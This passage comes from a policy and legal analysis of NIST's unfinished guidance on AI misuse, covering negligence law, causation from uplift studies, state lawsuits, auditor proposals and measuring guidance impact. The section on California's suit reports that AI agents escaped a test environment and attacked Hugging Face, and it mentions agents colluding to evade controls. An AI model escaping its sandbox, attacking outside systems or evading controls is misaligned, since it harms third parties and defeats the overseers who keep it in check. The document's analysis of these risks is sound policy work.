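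*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose a better filter would cost Larkfield $2 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion outbreak from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The expected harm falls by 0.003 × $1 billion, or $3 million, so Larkfield should have bought the filter.

Courts rarely do this calculation, and for AI misuse nobody could supply a reliable *P*. Judges and juries therefore look at other evidence of what a careful company would do, including industry custom and published standards. Breaking a safety statute or regulation can establish negligence, or at least create a presumption of it. Whether a company followed a voluntary standard is only evidence of whether it was careful.

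Common practice isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

A lawyer can also use a draft, but it carries less weight because the other side can reply that NIST had not reached a final position. In *City of New York v. Pullman* (1981), for instance, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of an interim staff report on subway cars because it did not contain the agency's findings. A lawyer might still get the misuse guidance admitted for a different purpose, to show which precautions developers knew about in January 2025, or might call an expert who relies on it. But the defence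 could also use the changes between the two drafts. If a victim's lawyer said Larkfield should have set a risk threshold, Larkfield could answer that AISI had recommended thresholds and then dropped them.

Finishing the guidance would have removed the objection that NIST was undecided, without turning AISI's many suggestions to "consider" something into firm duties. It might also have raised companies' legal risk. SIIA (2024) warned that companies might delay releases if publishing their risk management exposed them to liability.

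That fear has some basis in misuse cases. A company can often argue that a criminal's deliberate act, rather than its own carelessness, caused the harm. That argument is much weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and Larkfield's threat profile of the novice would show that Larkfield had foreseen it. But writing no profiles would not protect a company, because a victim could cite the guidance to argue that the company should have foreseen the crime.

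No guidance on care would solve the problem of proving causation. In Larkfield's study, 35 per cent of novices succeeded with the model and 20 per cent without it. If the study matched real conditions, and the model never hindered anyone, 20 of every 35 successful novices would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the model made the difference in a given case is

(35 − 20) / 35 ≈ 43 per cent.

A plaintiff usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, so on these figures alone the victim would lose even if Larkfield had been careless. The probability of causation would pass 50 per cent only if the model more than doubled the success rate. Evidence from the case itself could change the result, for example if the attacker's chat log showed the model correcting the mistake that had made him fail.

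### California's suit against OpenAI

A court in San Francisco may soon have to decide what counts as adequate safeguards at an AI company. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI there on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect the public.

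The suit centres on an incident in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents were involved and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

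OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If this were a negligence case, the first part of that reply would be an appeal to industry custom, a defense that failed for the tug owner in 1932.

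Bonta based the suit on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, rather than on negligence. He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). It might instead count misleading statements or affected customers, which could produce a far larger sum. The orders probably matter more than the penalties for a company of OpenAI's size.

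The deception claims don't need an outside standard, because Bonta can compare what OpenAI told the public about its monitoring with what it did, and he alleges that it broke its own internal policies. An outside standard would help more in deciding whether the safeguards themselves were unreasonable, since a judge would want to know what a careful developer does when testing a model that can hack.

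Even a finished version of the misuse guidance would have been a poor source for that answer, because AISI wrote about people who use models to do harm and the suit concerns the conduct of OpenAI's agents during testing. Some commenters wanted NIST to address the behavior of models themselves. In March 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology suggested that AISI treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, since agents might one day collude to evade controls. The Center for AI Policy asked for a companion document on misalignment and loss of control. NIST never wrote one, and for a case like California's that is a bigger loss than the final misuse guidance.

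Other plaintiffs have sued over what customers did with ChatGPT. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI of negligence, alleging unsafe design, inadequate safety testing and failure to warn. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the state's most prominent example is a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a student who had exchanged more than 270 messages with ChatGPT. In a California case from April, a woman says her former boyfriend used the chatbot to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. Her complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), makes a claim about uplift, alleging that he produced the reports at a volume and speed "that would not otherwise have been possible".

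These cases involve misuse, but on a much smaller scale than the weapons and large cyberattacks that mainly concerned AISI. An expert witness could still use AISI's general advice on testing and monitoring, but no plaintiff is known to have cited either draft.

Lawsuits are also a poor defence against the worst dangers. On 12 November four nonprofits sued five AI developers under the same California law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company that could never pay for a disaster has less reason to fear being sued over one, so precautions matter more. But the nonprofits argue that no reliable method exists to control these systems. If they are right, better guidance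 on safeguards would do little to make them controllable.

### Public criteria and independent testers

The government now judges powerful models by a classified benchmark, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them without citing any published safety standard. In an October memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu explains how outside assessors might check the benchmark. The Pentagon would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' fees, so they have no stake in the result. Security-cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that the extra step would take time and money.

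Liu wants NIST to publish criteria that define "trusted partners" by what an organisation does. No criteria exist yet, so a hospital network or power company that wants early access to a model to repair its defences cannot tell whether it qualifies.

The second proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), is about who checks the companies. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh point out that developers either evaluate their own models or choose the firms that do. They exaggerate in saying that safety claims rely "entirely" on these tests, since the government centre also tests models. But an auditor that depends on its client for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

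Under their plan, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that choose to join, and assign the auditors itself. If Larkfield joined, it would pay into a common fund and accept whichever auditor the clearinghouse sent, so it could no longer reward a lenient one. The plan's weak point is that joining is optional, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out unless customers or insurers insisted on an audit.

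Both proposals would make more use of public guidance like NIST's. An accredited auditor needs a list of things to check, and the records AISI recommended would be a good start. The argument for public criteria is strong, but it mostly supports writing a new document, because the misuse guidance would not have supplied what Liu wants. AISI suggested giving verified defenders early access to a very capable hacking model, but it set no criteria for who qualifies and no limit above which a model is too dangerous. A voluntary NIST document also could not have stopped the Commerce Department from acting against Anthropic.

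Garcia and Siegel Singh think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise, which is another reason for caution about relying on agencies. They want Congress to protect the oversight of private auditors. NIST was already part of a department whose head the president can replace, and the misuse guidance stalled within weeks of a new president taking office.

### Influence abroad

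SIIA told AISI that policymakers around the world had looked to NIST as a leader on AI risk since 2021, and urged NIST to help align different countries' rules. If that is right, the lack of a final version left a gap that the EU has largely filled with its Code of Practice. The Trump administration says it wants the United States to dominate AI standards, but that is difficult on a subject where it has no finished text.

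But a final version probably wouldn't have changed the European code. At AISI's earlier pace, NIST would have published it around 21 July 2025, eleven days after the code came out. The code's drafters could already read both of AISI's drafts, and they cited neither. NIST can also still influence foreign practice in other ways, such as joint tests with Britain and the early texts it writes for standards organisations. Of the five arguments that the loss matters, this one has the least evidence.

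### The case that little was lost

The guidance was voluntary, so nobody was released from an obligation when it stalled. Voluntary guidance can still have large effects later, intended or not. SIIA, an industry group, warned that lawmakers had begun to write NIST's voluntary guidance into law, citing Colorado's AI act. It therefore wanted AISI to write each practice as though a regulator might one day make it compulsory. So far, no legislature is known to have adopted the misuse guidance, and lawmakers have less reason to adopt a draft than a final version.

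When SIIA asked for the "aspirational" label, it also described efforts to understand and reduce misuse risk as being in their infancy. This is a good reason to be modest about measurement, because if NIST had finalized weak advice on uplift studies in 2025, companies might have followed it for years and been falsely reassured by the results. But the immaturity of the science was a better reason to publish a cautious final version than to publish none. NIST can issue new editions, as it did with its guide to attacks on AI systems, and much of the misuse guidance doesn't involve measurement. Larkfield doesn't need a mature science to limit which employees can copy its model's weights or to protect staff who report problems.

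Open models raise a harder problem. SIIA said that Objective 5, which asks developers to manage the risk before releasing a model, would be extremely difficult for anyone and perhaps impossible for developers of open models. It expected people to read "managing" the risk as reducing it to zero. AISI never meant that, and its second draft made marginal risk central, as SIIA had wanted. Monitoring is still a problem for open developers. But the Center for AI Policy proposed an appendix showing how to release models with different degrees of openness, so a final version might have been easier on open developers than the current draft.

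A related objection is that American guidance has no influence over Chinese developers, some of whose open models have weak safeguards, as the centre found with GLM-5.2. If American companies held back open models while Chinese companies did not, attackers would download the Chinese models. This argument is sound where the two countries' models are equally capable. It is weaker for an American model that is well ahead, because releasing its weights would give attackers capabilities they could not get elsewhere.

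Microsoft and Meta also now say in advance which risks they would not accept, which the second draft does not ask companies to do. For those two companies, a final version that followed the draft would have added little on that point. A company can rewrite its own promises whenever it likes, as Meta did in 2026, but the public draft already gives outsiders a fixed text to compare them with.

The most persuasive reason to think the loss was small is that developers, judges and legislators can still download the draft and read all of AISI's advice. But they can't read the version NIST would have written after the second round of comments, several of which were specific and easy to adopt. The Institute for Security and Technology drafted a new practice under which developers would study the misuse they had failed to detect and update their methods. The Center for AI Policy wanted companies to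 report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. CDT, which called the second draft a "marked improvement" on the first, asked for independent experts at every stage and for monitoring methods that show developers only anonymous, combined data about what users type.

The argument also gets weaker as the draft, particularly its appendix on hacking, becomes outdated. The general advice on planning, security and disclosure should stay useful for longer.

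### Would a final version have changed what companies do?

All of these arguments assume that guidance affects behaviour, but there is little evidence on whether it does. NIST commissioned a paper on the question from Julia Lane, a professor at New York University. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024) found no formal or shared method for measuring whether AI standards increase innovation and trust. It also quoted NIST's remark that most standards organisations do not track the impact of their standards after finishing them.

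Lane's paper had a similar history to the misuse guidance, but NIST eventually published a final version. NIST registered it as AI 100-7 and had approved it for release as a public draft by November 2024, but no NIST draft with that number is known. The 2024 version came out as a preprint instead. In January 2026 NIST published a revised version as a contractor report, marked final, with a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views. NIST could release the misuse guidance in a similar way. That would give people a stable text to cite, but not NIST's endorsement, which is the main thing the draft lacks.

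Lane's methods apply to the misuse guidance, although she writes about standards that recognised bodies approve by consensus and the guidance is not one of those. To find out whether a text changed companies' behaviour, a researcher needs to know what they did before and after it appeared, and what similar companies did without it.

Suppose reviewers score developers from 0 to 10 on how well they plan for misuse before training. Companies that adopt the guidance go from 5 to 8, while companies that do not adopt it go from 3 to 5. The adopters end up 3 points ahead of the others and 3 points above their own earlier score, so either comparison seems to show an effect of 3. But the other companies improved too. The usual correction is to subtract their improvement:

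(8 − 5) − (5 − 3) = 1.

On this estimate, the guidance raised the score by 1 point. The estimate is right only if both groups would have improved at the same rate without the guidance.

That assumption would be hard to defend for the misuse guidance. Lane warns that the companies helping to develop a standard or adopting it early tend to differ from the rest. Her example is LEED, a green building standard whose early adopters were probably unusual companies to begin with. Careful AI developers would likewise be the first to adopt advice on misuse. Other influences arrived at almost the same time, including the EU's code in 2025 and California's law in 2026. Every developer could also read the drafts on the day they appeared, so there is no comparison group without access to them. METR counts only twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, too few for detailed statistical analysis.

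Researchers would also have to choose what to measure. The share of harmful requests that get through a company's safeguards would be a better measure than the number of threat profiles it writes, if the same testers used comparable methods before and after the company adopted the guidance. Profiles are easy to count, but a company can write excellent ones and still have a filter that anyone can get past. Successful attacks with biological weapons are far too rare to be a useful measure. The centre is well placed to collect figures on harmful requests through its testing agreements.

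A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. NIST could offer free help with the guidance to a random half of the small developers that asked for it, and later test the safeguards of all the developers that asked. Lane notes that such trials can be extremely expensive, while studies based on existing data can be quite cheap. She mentions a federal task force that recommended spending $5 million a year to evaluate a $2.6 billion, six-year AI research programme, a little over 1 per cent of the programme's cost. The same share of the centre's $10 million budget for 2026 would be about $115,000, so the centre would have to start with existing data.

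The four company frameworks that do not cite the misuse guidance also do not cite two related documents that NIST did finish, which suggests that finishing a document is not enough to make companies cite it. The comparison is weak, because it covers only four companies and the misuse guidance is closer to the subject of their frameworks than either finished document. Still, it is some evidence that the largest developers would not have behaved very differently if NIST had finished the guidance in 2025. A final version would probably have made more difference to smaller companies, government buyers and courts, which have less expertise of their own and more reason to care whether NIST stands behind a text.
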